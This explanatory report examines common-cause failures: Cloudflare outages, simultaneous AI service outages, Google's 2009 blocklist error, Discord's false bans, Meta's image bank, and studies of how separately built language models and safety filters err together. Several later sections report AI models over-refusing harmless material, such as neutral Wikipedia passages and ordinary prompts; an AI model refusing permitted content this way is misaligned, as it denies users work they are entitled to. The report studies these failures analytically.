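Cloudflare failed again on December 5, 2025, for about 25 minutes. The affected customers accounted for roughly 28% of the web traffic it handles (Cloudflare, 2025). The change that caused the failure spread in the same way as the November one, but the trigger was not a classifier.

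Cloudflare was responding to a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. To inspect larger requests for attacks, it began gradually rolling out an increase in the amount of data its firewall held in memory, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off through a different system, which sent the instruction to every server within seconds.

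The instruction used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. Engineers had used the switch many times, but never on a rule that ran other rules. The old proxy skipped the rule as instructed, then tried to read its missing results and returned an error. The new proxy did not have this bug. In November, the old proxy had failed less severely than the new one, so neither version was consistently safer.

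After the November outage, Cloudflare planned to add more global kill switches. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a commentary from Surfing Complexity, a blog on system failures, defends them as a way to respond when software behaves unexpectedly. A company does need a quick way to disable a harmful fault, but a switch that reaches every server is itself a shared component, and using it in an untested way can do more damage than the fault it was meant to fix.

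Both outages began with a security measure and a configuration change that reached the whole network almost immediately. Cloudflare already released new software in steps, starting with its own employees, but had exempted configuration changes.

### What Cloudflare changed

By May 2026, Cloudflare had reported completing the work that would have prevented both outages. A new system called Snapstone releases most configuration changes gradually, monitors the results and reverses a change if something goes wrong. Software that can't read a new file now keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If no old file is available, the bot detector fails open, letting traffic through. Engineers decided case by case whether other products should do the same or stop traffic.

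Cloudflare also began dividing some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. On Workers, its service for running customers' programs, updates now go to free customers first, which better protects paying customers. Cloudflare expects a bad Workers update to affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system detects and reverses it.

Cloudflare had to revise its view of speed to do this. In November, Prince had defended rapid delivery of the feature file as essential against changing attacks. A month later, Cloudflare wrote that near-instant changes were useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Slower delivery gives attackers more time before a new defence reaches every site, but the added risk is probably small if the delay is minutes rather than days.

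These measures address the November crash better than the false scores. Keeping the old file helps when the new one is unreadable, but a badly retrained model could load normally and still score ordinary visitors as bots. A gradual release would catch that mistake only if someone monitored the scores or the share of blocked visitors, because the error count would stay flat. Each team at Cloudflare chooses which signals to monitor for its own releases, so the protection depends on those choices.

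The repair work also caused an outage on February 20, 2026. Cloudflare (2026) traces it to new software for removing customers' internet addresses from its network. Staff had been doing this by hand, and the company was automating it as part of the same programme to make changes safer.

### A content filter on the same network

Cloudflare now also provides a safety classifier in the narrower sense. Radwan and Deschamps, in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, introduced a filter for unsafe prompts built with Llama, Meta's family of language models. The product, since renamed AI Security for Apps, checks prompts before they reach a customer's AI application. As with the bot score, the customer's own rules determine what happens next. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release in March and said that IBM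 had chosen the product for its own cloud customers. Those customers may depend on Cloudflare's filter without buying anything directly from Cloudflare.

The fault in this product on October 27, 2026, affected its detection of unsafe topics. Cloudflare opened the incident at 16:31 UTC and was working on a fix three minutes later. The effect on users would have depended on how the detection failed. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* describes a field that becomes "true" when the filter finds an unsafe topic. If the field stayed empty or false, a rule that blocks unsafe prompts would have let them through. If the failure interrupted the request, harmless prompts would have been lost too.

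### Three AI services down on September 3, 2026

On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that single services often failed, but that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. Many people suspected a shared cause, and Cloudflare was an obvious candidate after the November 2025 incident. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* quotes Cloudflare denying any significant disruption. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also reported no downtime in their cloud services.

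The companies gave separate explanations. Anthropic reported errors on several Claude models from 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and later blamed an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its data centre in Memphis, and Grok was down for about three and a half hours from 6:30. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI found a routing error that began around 7:43 and fixed it at about 8:17, then had a second period of errors. None of the companies mentioned a safety classifier, a bot detector or any other safeguard in its explanation.

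Two of the three incidents may be linked. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" for the Memphis outage. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company did not name those partners and that Anthropic had not said whether its own problem was related. If it was, two competing AI services failed because they shared a building, a more ordinary common cause than a shared classifier.

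Users on X suggested that the other two outages caused OpenAI's, as people who could not reach Claude or Grok turned to ChatGPT. The timing fits, since OpenAI's routing error began more than an hour after the first problems at Anthropic. But OpenAI's explanation does not mention extra traffic, and a coincidence is also possible. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that the providers had identified no common cause. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear explanation, companies can't assess how much their providers depend on the same infrastructure or how likely such a failure is to recur.

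## Wrong matches in blocklists: Google in 2009 and Discord in 2026

A blocklist can cause a widespread stop even when the software that reads it works as designed. On January 31, 2009, Google's search engine marked every website in its results as dangerous because someone had added a slash to a list of harmful addresses. Between May and July 2026, the chat platform Discord banned about 8,400 accounts after its software matched harmless pictures, such as chessboards and game screens, to known harmful material.

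Google's list held web addresses, while Discord's software compares fingerprints, or hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file. A fingerprint lets a company recognise a known image without storing a copy of it. Platforms use fingerprints mainly against child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Tech Coalition, the technology companies' child-safety association, writes in *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* that fingerprint matching accounts for the vast majority of the CSAM that companies identify and report.

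### Exact matches and similar matches

Some fingerprinting methods, such as the widely used MD5, match only identical files. Saving a picture again at lower quality gives it a completely different fingerprint. Accidental matches are extremely rare, but anyone can avoid a match by changing the file slightly.

Perceptual fingerprints, such as those made by Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stay similar when a picture changes a little. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) explains the usual method, drawing on Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom. A program turns the picture grey, shrinks it to a very low resolution and divides it into squares. Each square gets a value based on its brightness compared with its neighbours. Two pictures match if their values are close enough.

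Unlike an exact list, this kind of blocklist needs a threshold for how close a match must be. Suppose a fingerprint covers 64 squares and records only whether each one is brighter than the next. If the values were random, two unrelated pictures would agree on about 32 squares. If a system compared every upload with 6.3 million listed fingerprints and allowed up to four differences, it would wrongly match about one picture in four million. If it allowed up to ten, it would wrongly match about 6% of all pictures. Real systems use longer fingerprints, which make chance matches much rarer.

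Pictures aren't random, though, and those with plain patterns are especially likely to have similar fingerprints. Shrinking a picture of a chessboard, a spreadsheet or a game inventory removes the pieces, text or items and leaves rows of light and dark squares, which are nearly the same for many unrelated pictures. If a list included an illegal photograph in which a tiled wall filled most of the frame, its fingerprint could resemble the fingerprints of all these pictures. Longer fingerprints help less here, because regular patterns also match in the extra squares.

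### One slash at Google

Google's error came from an entry that was too broad, not from resemblance. Address lists often let one entry cover many pages, so an entry for a site's download folder covers everything in that folder. On that Saturday in 2009, Google updated its list of sites that install malicious software. Dark Reading's *Google typo causes malware warning misfire* quotes the company's explanation that the update contained the entry "/" by mistake and that "'/' expands to all URLs". Every search result then carried the message "This site may harm your computer".

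In *This site may harm your computer??*, Slee (2009) describes looking for a magazine article and finding the warning on every result, then on the BBC and Wikipedia too. Google's links no longer led to the sites, and the page meant to give details about a listed site returned a server error. Google was "basically offline" for Slee's household.

Google's servers received updates at staggered times, so users didn't all see the warnings at once. According to Virus Bulletin (2009), a computer security publication, the warnings began to appear between 6:27 and 6:40 a.m. Pacific time. Google restored the earlier version of the list, and the warnings began to disappear between 7:10 and 7:25. No user had them for longer than about 40 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009) reported that the problem lasted nearly an hour, roughly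 the time between the first and last warnings across all users.

Google's staggered rollout protected nobody, because the faulty list reached everyone within 13 minutes and the correction took 43 minutes to start arriving. If Google had spread the update evenly over three hours, only about a quarter of users would have received the faulty list before the correction began, assuming staff had noticed the problem just as quickly.

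The normal process for correcting a wrong entry also failed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Labeled My Site* (2009) quotes Google as saying that it worked with a non-profit, StopBadware.org, on the criteria for the list and on a process for removing sites from it. Google's warning page referred users to StopBadware for more information. Krebs (2009) published a statement from StopBadware that millions of people had tried to visit its website and knocked it offline. A working website would not have helped much, because the process dealt with individual sites and this entry covered every site.

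### Gmail's other signals

Gmail also used Google's malware filters. Writing for Google in *This morning's spam filter issue*, Taylor (2009) said that Gmail had mistakenly sent some legitimate messages to spam folders between 6:00 and 8:00 a.m. That period starts 27 minutes before the first search warnings. Taylor may have rounded the times, or Gmail may have received the faulty list earlier.

Gmail misfiled only some messages, while the search engine marked every result. A plausible reason, suggested by HotHardware's *Google's Malware Fiasco Spreads to Gmail*, is that the malware filters were one of hundreds of signals in Gmail's spam filter. Suppose a filter sends a message to spam at five points, and a link to a listed site adds two. A message that would otherwise score one point scores three and still reaches the inbox, but a newsletter that would otherwise score four scores six and goes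 to spam. The search engine had no other signals to weigh against the list, so the wrong entry was enough to mark every result.

Google's rollback did not move the misfiled messages back, so Google had to develop a separate fix. By February 2 it had restored the messages to most people's inboxes, according to Softpedia's *Google's Malware Filters Error also Affected Gmail* (2009). It's unclear whether browsers that relied on Google's list of dangerous sites also blocked pages that morning. If they didn't, people could have avoided the fault by typing a site's address directly.

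Google promised to add robust checks of the file. A simple check would test each new list against a few hundred well-known sites and reject the list if any of them matched. This would have caught the slash immediately, but it would miss a wrong entry for one small shop. The shop would still have to discover the mistake and ask for a correction.

### Chessboards on Discord

Discord's fault lasted for weeks. The company explained it in a thread on X, which donn (2026) copied to the forum Tildes in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*. When Discord's software matches an upload to known harmful material, it is supposed to pause uploads from that account while a staff member reviews the picture. If the reviewer clears it, the pause should end. If the reviewer confirms that it is illegal, Discord removes it, permanently bans the user and reports them to the National Center for Missing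 and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such cases. Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes these last three steps.

A bug made the software ban accounts instead of pausing their uploads. Reviewers then examined the pictures and cleared the accounts, apparently correctly, but the same bug prevented the software from lifting the bans.

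The pause was a graded trigger that limited one function of one account until the review ended. With the pause working, a false match would only have prevented someone from uploading pictures for a while, which is annoying but easy to reverse. Without it, people went from normal use to losing their accounts because of a match that nobody had checked yet, which was level-skipping inside a single platform.

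The pictures included screenshots of game inventories and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), spreadsheets. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that one user claimed to have been permanently suspended for alleged CSAM after posting a Minecraft screenshot. The bans reached only about one in 24,000 of Discord's more than 200 million monthly users, but the accusation is among the worst that a platform can make.

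About 8,200 of the bans happened between May and early July, and another 200 over the weekend before Discord's explanation. Some press reports give 8,200 as the total, but Discord's wording implies a total of 8,400. The weekend bans brought the matter to public attention, although their rate was not unusually high. They averaged 100 a day, while the earlier bans averaged about 130 a day even if they began on May 1.

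Each ban would have looked like one person's account problem until a user publicly connected the cases. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) traces the controversy to that user's post, which claimed that any picture of a square grid led to a ban. Discord could have found the bug sooner by comparing the accounts its reviewers had cleared with the accounts that were still banned. The company promised better safeguards and said it had reinstated everyone, but a user-written note on its X post disputed that claim.

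### Whether other companies had the same match

Discord has not said which database or matching method produced the false matches, so it is unknown whether the faulty entries came from a source that other companies use. Discord takes part in several exchanges and also has its own fingerprints and detection model.

Companies share fingerprints of known CSAM mainly through NCMEC. When someone reports an illegal image, PhotoDNA calculates its fingerprint, and NCMEC stores the fingerprint in a database that companies can check uploads against. By December 2023, the database held more than 6.3 million fingerprints, and databases around the world held more than 29 million. Once a company finds and reports a new image, every participating platform can detect it automatically.

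Companies also share lists of web addresses. Discord (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in an April letter that it was adding sources of web addresses to its automated detection, including information from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against CSAM. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs a separate fingerprint database of terrorist content for companies.

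Discord's own model is a likely alternative source of the false matches. PhotoDNA can find only copies and near-copies of listed images, so Discord built a model that also considers what a picture depicts. In Semafor's 2023 interview *How advances in AI can make content moderation harder — and easier*, a Discord representative describes looking for new images by their visual similarity to those already on the list. A method meant to find unlisted pictures has to accept looser matches. donn blames a neural network in the title of the post, while PetaPixel, relying on a Reddit user's comment, points to perceptual fingerprints. Discord's phrase "similarity matching" could describe either.

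If a shared entry was responsible, other platforms using the same database could have matched the same chessboards. They might still have avoided wrongful bans, because each company decides how close a match must be and what happens after one, and the bug that turned a pause into a ban was in Discord's own system.

Discord's statements about human review are also hard to reconcile. In July, it wrote that staff always review flagged content before Discord takes any action. But in the April letter, it described a growing category of known CSAM for which its systems remove the content, act against the account and file a report "fully automatically". The July statement may refer only to similar matches, like Discord's 2023 promise of human review for anything that was not an exact PhotoDNA match. Discord has not linked the expansion of automatic action to the bug, which began causing bans no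 more than about two months later.

The quality of the list matters more when action is automatic. Discord acts automatically only on fingerprints that its own experts have validated or that come from trusted sources such as NCMEC. This spares reviewers from looking at the same abuse again, but if an entry were wrong, everyone who uploaded the matching picture could lose their account and be reported without anyone having looked at the picture.

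Mistakes can enter an exchange through the reports it draws on. Discord acknowledged in the letter that its earlier reports to NCMEC had contained other objectionable content along with potential CSAM. It has since changed its tools so that reviewers select the specific files to send. Discord didn't say that any of the extra material ended up in the fingerprint database, and NCMEC may well have filtered it out.

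### A cartoon in Meta's image bank

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the national police crest and depicted police violence. Meta, which owns Facebook, had wrongly added the cartoon to a Media Matching Service bank, a collection of images that its software can automatically remove wherever they appear. Because of this entry, the software removed the user's post and many others.

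The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in September 2022. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* quotes its finding that 215 users had appealed removals of the cartoon and 98% had won. Removals probably outnumbered appeals, since many people don't appeal. Meta nevertheless left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

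The removed posts did contain the listed cartoon, so the matching worked correctly and stricter matching would have saved few of them. The mistake was the decision to list the cartoon, which the software then applied every time someone posted the image. The Oversight Board warned in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) that such lists can amplify the effect of wrong decisions.

Each successful appeal corrected the decision on one post but left the blocklist entry in place. Together, the appeals were overwhelming evidence that the entry was wrong. Suppose reviewers wrongly grant one in five appeals when an image does break the rules. If ten reviewers judge the same image independently, the chance that all ten wrongly grant the appeal is about one in ten million. A rule that sent an image back for review after ten successful appeals would have flagged the cartoon after about 5% of the successful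 appeals it eventually received.

Meta began building something similar. Its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to find the causes of repeated false positives. Teams that had no way to flag doubtful entries for another review were developing one. The Board also wanted Meta to set a time limit for removing an image once someone had identified it for review.

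The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022), a digital-rights group, thought the bank was probably Meta's in-house database, but could not tell whether Meta kept it separate from the fingerprints it received through the terrorism forum. The case therefore shows that one entry can affect many posts, but not that it can affect several companies.

### Withdrawing an entry that others have copied

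The company that notices a mistake in a shared list often can't correct it. Suppose NCMEC's database contained the fingerprint of a harmless picture and Discord's reviewers noticed. Discord could ignore that fingerprint, which would help its own users immediately, but other platforms would continue to match the picture until NCMEC withdrew the entry and they updated their copies. In its public descriptions of the exchange, Discord explains how confirmed images are added to the database but not how mistaken entries are removed.

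Each platform would also have to reverse what it had already done. Google's corrected list did not move messages out of spam folders, and the decisions by Discord's reviewers did not reopen the accounts. To undo the effects of one wrong entry, a platform needs a record of which entry caused each removal or ban. Without that record, it has to wait for people to complain, and some of them have lost the account they would normally use to do so.

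Automatic reports are even harder to take back, because another organisation has already received them. In the Tildes post, donn worries that under proposed European rules on scanning private messages, a false match on a picture of a grid could lead to a report to the police.

### Address lists and AI agents

The clearest example of a central address list for AI agents is the one OpenAI's Aura check uses. An agent that uses an ordinary browser such as Chrome probably also gets Google's Safe Browsing warnings, unless its operator has turned them off. An agent that downloads pages with its own software may not check any list. Developers of AI browsers rarely make clear which lists their products use.

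Someone who saw Google's warning about the BBC's website in 2009 could guess that it was wrong. An agent instructed to stop at security warnings would stop anyway, and so would every other agent that relied on the same list, whatever page it was trying to open. Unlike the gas detector's data sheet, an entry like Google's slash could therefore halt agents that had no document in common.

The length of the stop would depend on how long the agents kept each answer, which is 24 hours in Aura's case. Suppose a list like this wrongly blocks a supplier's website for 40 minutes, and 1,000 agents use the site all day. If every agent checks the list each time it opens a page, all 1,000 lose access for 40 minutes. If each agent stores its answer for 24 hours and the checks are spread evenly over the day, only about 28 agents check during those 40 minutes. The other 972 still have a correct answer stored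 and keep their access. But the 28 keep the wrong answer for a full day, even after the list is corrected, unless someone clears it.

The average loss is 40 minutes per agent in both cases. Storing the verdicts turns one short simultaneous stop into a few long ones that begin at different times, which makes the common cause much harder to recognise. Storing them would offer less protection if all the agents started work at 9 a.m. and so checked the list at the same time every day. An error at that hour could block nearly all of them until the next morning.

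## Do separately built filters trip on the same inputs? The experiments

Everyone who relied on Google's list in 2009 got the same wrong entry. Two companies that each train their own safety classifier share no list or software, so a mistake at one does not automatically reach the other. Their classifiers may still make the same mistakes, either because the developers used similar training texts or because some harmless texts resemble dangerous ones so closely that almost any classifier flags them. Most of the relevant experiments test language models that answer exam questions or write programs. The studies of moderation mainly compare how strict the systems are.

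### Error rates and error overlap

Suppose two companies test their filters on the same 10,000 harmless texts, and each filter flags 200 of them, or 2%. If the two sets of flags are unrelated, the second filter will flag about 2% of the first filter's 200, which is 4 texts.

| | Filter B flags | Filter B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A flags | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Filter A passes | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
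| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The totals don't determine the number in the top left cell. It would be 0 if the filters never flagged the same text and 200 if they always did, and both companies would report a false-trip rate of 2% either way. A company that keeps filter B as a backup for filter A would recover all of its blocked texts if the number were 0 and none if it were 200.

Two filters can flag many of the same texts without having anything in common beyond the topic they target. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 texts mention poisons or weapons, and each filter flags a random 40% of those and none of the rest. Each filter still flags 200 texts, but on average both flag 80 of the same ones, twenty times as many as in the table.

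*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that two systems both fail, based on earlier work on software reliability by Eckhardt and Lee. The chance is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the two rates rise and fall together from one input to the next. In the example, the product is 0.0004 and the covariance is 0.0076, so the alarming texts account for nearly all of the overlap. The formula assumes that the two failures are independent for any given text. That may not be true of filters with similar training, and their overlap could then be even larger.

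The ratio of the actual overlap to the overlap expected from chance is 20 here. Its maximum depends on the error rates, and is 50 for two filters that each flag 2% of texts but only 2 for filters that each flag half.

This limits what the FalseReject test can show about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. Both refused so many of the prompts that they can have refused the same one at most about 1.5 times as often as they would have if their refusals were unrelated. Such a low ratio is not good evidence of weak agreement, because every prompt in the test was chosen to look alarming, and the test therefore misses the overlap that comes from prompts being alarming. In the example above, the ratio is 20 across all 10,000 texts but exactly 1 within the 500 alarming ones.

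### Shared training data

In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which is that systems with shared components, such as training data or an underlying model, will more often fail the same people. They measured this with the same kind of ratio, dividing the rate at which all the systems failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated.

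To test the effect of shared data, the researchers trained small groups of simple models on American census records and on German credit contracts. Each model in a group had a different job, such as predicting whether someone was employed or had health insurance. The models in a group either all trained on the same records or each trained on its own random sample from the same source. Error rates were almost identical either way, but models trained on the same records generally made errors about the same people more often.

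In some runs, however, the two arrangements gave equal results, or the separate records did worse. The gap also closed as the training sets grew, because large random samples from one source resemble each other. Two guard models trained on large collections of similar prompts might therefore make similar mistakes even if the collections shared no prompts.

The experiments with shared foundation models partly contradicted the hypothesis. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed together more often than models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images and text. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch had learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, which CLIP's much broader training helped the others avoid. For both images and text, training only a small final layer on top of an unchanged foundation model produced more joint failures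 than retraining the whole model.

These results suggest that, for safety filters, a shared set of labelled prompts could matter more than a shared base model. The evidence is indirect because the models in each group did different jobs. Safety filters all do roughly the same job, which probably makes their errors more alike.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from far more models: 349 language models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 answering 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time.

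Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for these factors. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Goel and colleagues, also from 2025, that found the same trend with a different measure.

One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, stood out by giving the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who used one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing, and could not have predicted this from the suppliers' names.

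These percentages don't apply directly to filters. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but a filter can misjudge a harmless text in only one way, by flagging it. Two filters that both misjudge a harmless text have therefore made the same mistake, so this measure would be 100% for any pair. Simultaneous trips depend on how often both filters wrongly flag the same text. Models that choose the same wrong answers have probably learned some of the same misconceptions, which would also make them fail on the same questions, but the percentages don't measure how often that happens.

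A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer, because each decision is yes or no. They had 20 language models rate résumés against job descriptions, then simulated employers that each picked one of the models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, around 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had decided at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, and some employers had picked the same model, so shared errors explain only part of the difference.

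*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) put legal questions to 15 models. All 15 failed on 1.6% of the questions. Even if each model had missed half the questions, all 15 would have missed the same one only about once in 33,000 questions if their errors were independent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

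If filters behaved in the same way, they would rarely all block the same harmless text, but this would still happen hundreds of times more often than if their errors were unrelated. On most other texts, at least one filter would be correct. The operator would still have to know which one, and voting was a poor way to identify it in the legal test.

### Programs that fail the same tests

Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the result most versions give. This protects against mistakes only if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

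Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, using three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests, then checked whether the rest failed the same further tests. Each test has only two outcomes, pass or fail, so this experiment resembles a filter more closely than a multiple-choice exam does.

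The comparison starts with the number of failures two programs would share by chance. If each fails 2 tests out of 10, they will share 0.4 failures on average. The researchers subtract this figure from the actual number of shared failures and divide by the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. If both programs in this example fail the same two tests, the score is 3. A score of 0 would mean the failures were unrelated.

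The average score was 2.04, and about 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39. The score tends to grow with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, which may explain part of the rise.

A single program had an average reliability of 0.88, meaning that it passed every test 88% of the time. A majority vote among five programs raised this to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if their failures had been unrelated. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the style of instruction barely changed which tests the programs failed. An operator who builds two filters by giving one model two differently worded policies may therefore get less variety than expected.

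In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues found that better models made more similar errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models overlapped less with other models. Their least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80, while a pair of weaker models scored 2.40. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong. For two strong models, those are mostly hard or misleading questions, and perhaps some where the official answer is wrong and both models are right. Nogueira and colleagues measured whether failures fell on the same tests, and strong models avoid many of the simple mistakes that weak models share.

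It is therefore too early to conclude that safety filters will trip together more often as AI improves. Filters are usually small models, chosen for speed and cost, and in the programming study the weaker models' failures overlapped most. All twelve models in that study are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment more directly, with programs written by coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Ghanem's summary, the 48 programs had many failures in common, mostly where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so separately built programs can give substantial protection even when their failures are far from independent.

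Safety policies have ambiguous passages too. If a policy prohibits "instructions for handling toxic substances" and doesn't mention workplace safety, several developers could independently train filters that block the gas detector's data sheet.

### Moderation systems with different policies

Studies have found large disagreements between moderation systems. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems. Two were the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four were general language models instructed to detect hate speech, and the last was Google's Perspective, which scores comments for toxicity. The researchers built the sentences from templates so they could attach the same insult or compliment to each of 125 groups of people.

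On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's service gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.943, and Perspective gave them 0.514. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 with Mistral's service and 0.417 with OpenAI's.

Filters with different average scores can still make overlapping errors. Suppose two filters rank 10,000 harmless texts in the same order of danger, but one flags the top 1,000 and the other only the top 200. Their false-trip rates differ by a factor of five, yet the first filter flags every text that the second one flags. A company that used the stricter filter as a backup for the other would never recover a blocked text.

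The harmless sentences are better evidence, because some of their average scores are extreme enough to limit how many sentences both services could have flagged. Positive sentences about white nationalists averaged above 0.99 with Mistral's service and 0.02 with OpenAI's. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the data that Mistral's service flags anything above about 0.63 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40. Given those thresholds, Mistral's service must have flagged at least 97% of the sentences, and OpenAI's no more than about 6%. At least nine in ten therefore triggered Mistral's service but not OpenAI's.

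The researchers explain that Mistral's service and Perspective appear to give heavy weight to the group named in the sentence, while OpenAI's service appears to give heavy weight to the tone of the whole sentence. A company could reasonably want to block praise of white nationalists, so this is partly a difference in policy rather than a false positive from one service.

Scores were closest where the wording left little doubt. For hateful sentences containing one of three severe slurs, the standard deviation between systems was only 0.09 to 0.12. But slurs did not make separately built systems flag the same sentences when the context was positive. When the researchers put racial slurs for Black people into friendly sentences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores of 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's service gave 0.018 to 0.142.

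*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a study by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented in February 2026, found similar differences in how chatbots answer sensitive questions. It covers more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to questions and statements in 13 languages, with some prompts sent from 12 countries. It counts outright refusals and "soft" moderation, such as evasive answers and long disclaimers. For statements about sexuality from the German collection, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54.4% of its replies and GPT-4.1 moderated 6.9%. For Chinese religious topics, DeepSeek's online service moderated 41.4% and GPT-4o mini moderated 1.7%.

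Rates this far apart limit the overlap. On the German statements, both models can have moderated at most 6.9% of replies. High rates instead guarantee some overlap. Across all the models, the average rate for generally dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb, was about 70%. Two models that each moderate 70% of the same requests must both moderate at least 40% of them. Those trips are mostly correct, however, and an agent that receives a long disclaimer can usually keep working.

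Even copies of the same model behaved differently. DeepSeek V3 moderated about 24% of replies on Chinese religious topics when the researchers ran it on their own servers, compared with 41.4% through DeepSeek's hosted service. The researchers suspect that the hosted version has additional safety layers. Two companies using the same model may therefore get different refusals if only one uses the developer's hosted version.

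### Refusals of encyclopedia text

The sensitive questions in that study were meant to provoke moderation. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, used neutral text instead, so their results are better evidence about false trips. They collected 3,121 passages from Wikipedia on 421 social and political topics and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them. They also sent the passages to OpenAI's moderation service. Their system, AI Watchman, repeats the test every two weeks.

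Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, close to the 2% in the table. Two systems at the ends of that range would refuse about 37 and 122 of the passages. If their refusals were unrelated, both would refuse only one or two of the same passages. If the stricter system refused everything the other did, they would have 37 in common. The rates fit both possibilities, but comparing the refusals passage by passage would easily distinguish between them. The passages and the code are public, so other researchers could do this with current models.

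The differences between topics suggest that separately built filters have limited overlap on some of them. DeepSeek refused passages on politically sensitive Chinese topics at high rates, while OpenAI's systems did not. These refusals probably reflect Chinese law, which requires AI companies to follow official values, and American developers have no reason to copy them.

Repeating the test also shows when refusals change. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more content about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion. OpenAI makes both models and had announced neither change. Changes like these could create or reduce overlap between two companies' filters. If several companies tightened their filters in response to the same news event, products with no shared component could start refusing the same articles within weeks of each other.

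### Training models whose errors don't coincide

Developers might be able to reduce the overlap deliberately. In the theoretical paper *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether someone with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. They compare this with the ideal case, in which every model has its own independent dataset. If a model trained on a random dataset misjudges a given text with probability q, k models trained on k independent datasets all misjudge it with probability q<sup>k</sup>. For five models and a q of 20%, that is about 0.03%.

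Whether one dataset can come close to this depends on why the models fail. Sometimes they fail because the data lack the necessary examples. Suppose one text in 10,000 is a safety data sheet, and a filter can learn that these are harmless only if its training data include at least one. A random set of 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none. Every filter trained on such a set may then block data sheets, so training more filters on the same texts doesn't help.

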